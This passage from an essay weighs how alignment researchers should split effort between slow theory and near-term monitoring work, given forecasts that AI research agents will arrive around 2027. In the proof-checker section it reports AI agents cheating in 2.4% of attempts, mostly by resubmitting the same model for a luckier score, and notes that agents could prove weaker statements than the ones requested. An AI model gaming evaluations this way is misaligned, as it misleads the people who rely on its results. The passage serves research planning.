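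If AI speeds up proofs much more than definitions, most of the remaining time will go into finding the right definitions. Suppose a theory needs 30 years of work, with 25 spent on proofs and calculations and five on finding the right concepts. Making the proofs and calculations a hundred times faster cuts the total to just over five years, which is still too slow for 2027. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes a similar bottleneck inside AI companies. By August, AI was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but people still set the higher-level directions. The companies expect to hand over that part too, between 2027 and 2028.

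### What should researchers do now?

Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027, and doubts that AI can find the right concepts by then, has little reason to start on a theory that will take a long time to develop. Dewey's 10% was the chance that a *mature* theory would help. If the theory has a one in five chance of maturing in time, the chance that it matures and helps is only 2%. It would then be better to work on evaluating, monitoring and correcting present models, and to try to gain time. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align AI that capable. A long enough slowdown would also make slow theoretical work more worthwhile.

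Someone who shares the forecast but trusts AI to do most of the mathematics should stop proving theorems by hand and work on stating them. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour for experiments, in which people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Theorists could divide their work in a similar way. For example, under Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs theorem, the agent can call on its mentor for an astronomical number of steps. AI could look for a tighter limit, or for a computable version that keeps the guarantee, while people work out which catastrophes the guarantee needs to cover.

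Theory has an advantage here if the agents can't be trusted. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it or how often it's resubmitted. An agent could still prove a slightly weaker statement than the one people wanted. People would therefore have to read the statement carefully, but they wouldn't have to read 76,000 lines of proof.

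If the panel's dates are right, there is less reason to choose between theory and more immediate work. Theorists would have more than two decades, about as long as dynamic programming took to reach economics, and so would have time to recover from some wrong definitions. Since nobody knows which forecast is right, it makes sense to put more people on work that can help soon and keep a smaller number on theory, especially the parts that agents could take over.

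Researchers can test how far AI will shorten the search for concepts. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that researchers know the right answer. The history of Q-learning would make a demanding version of this test. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1987, give it the pole-balancing paper, and see whether its output connects the paper to Bellman's dynamic programming.
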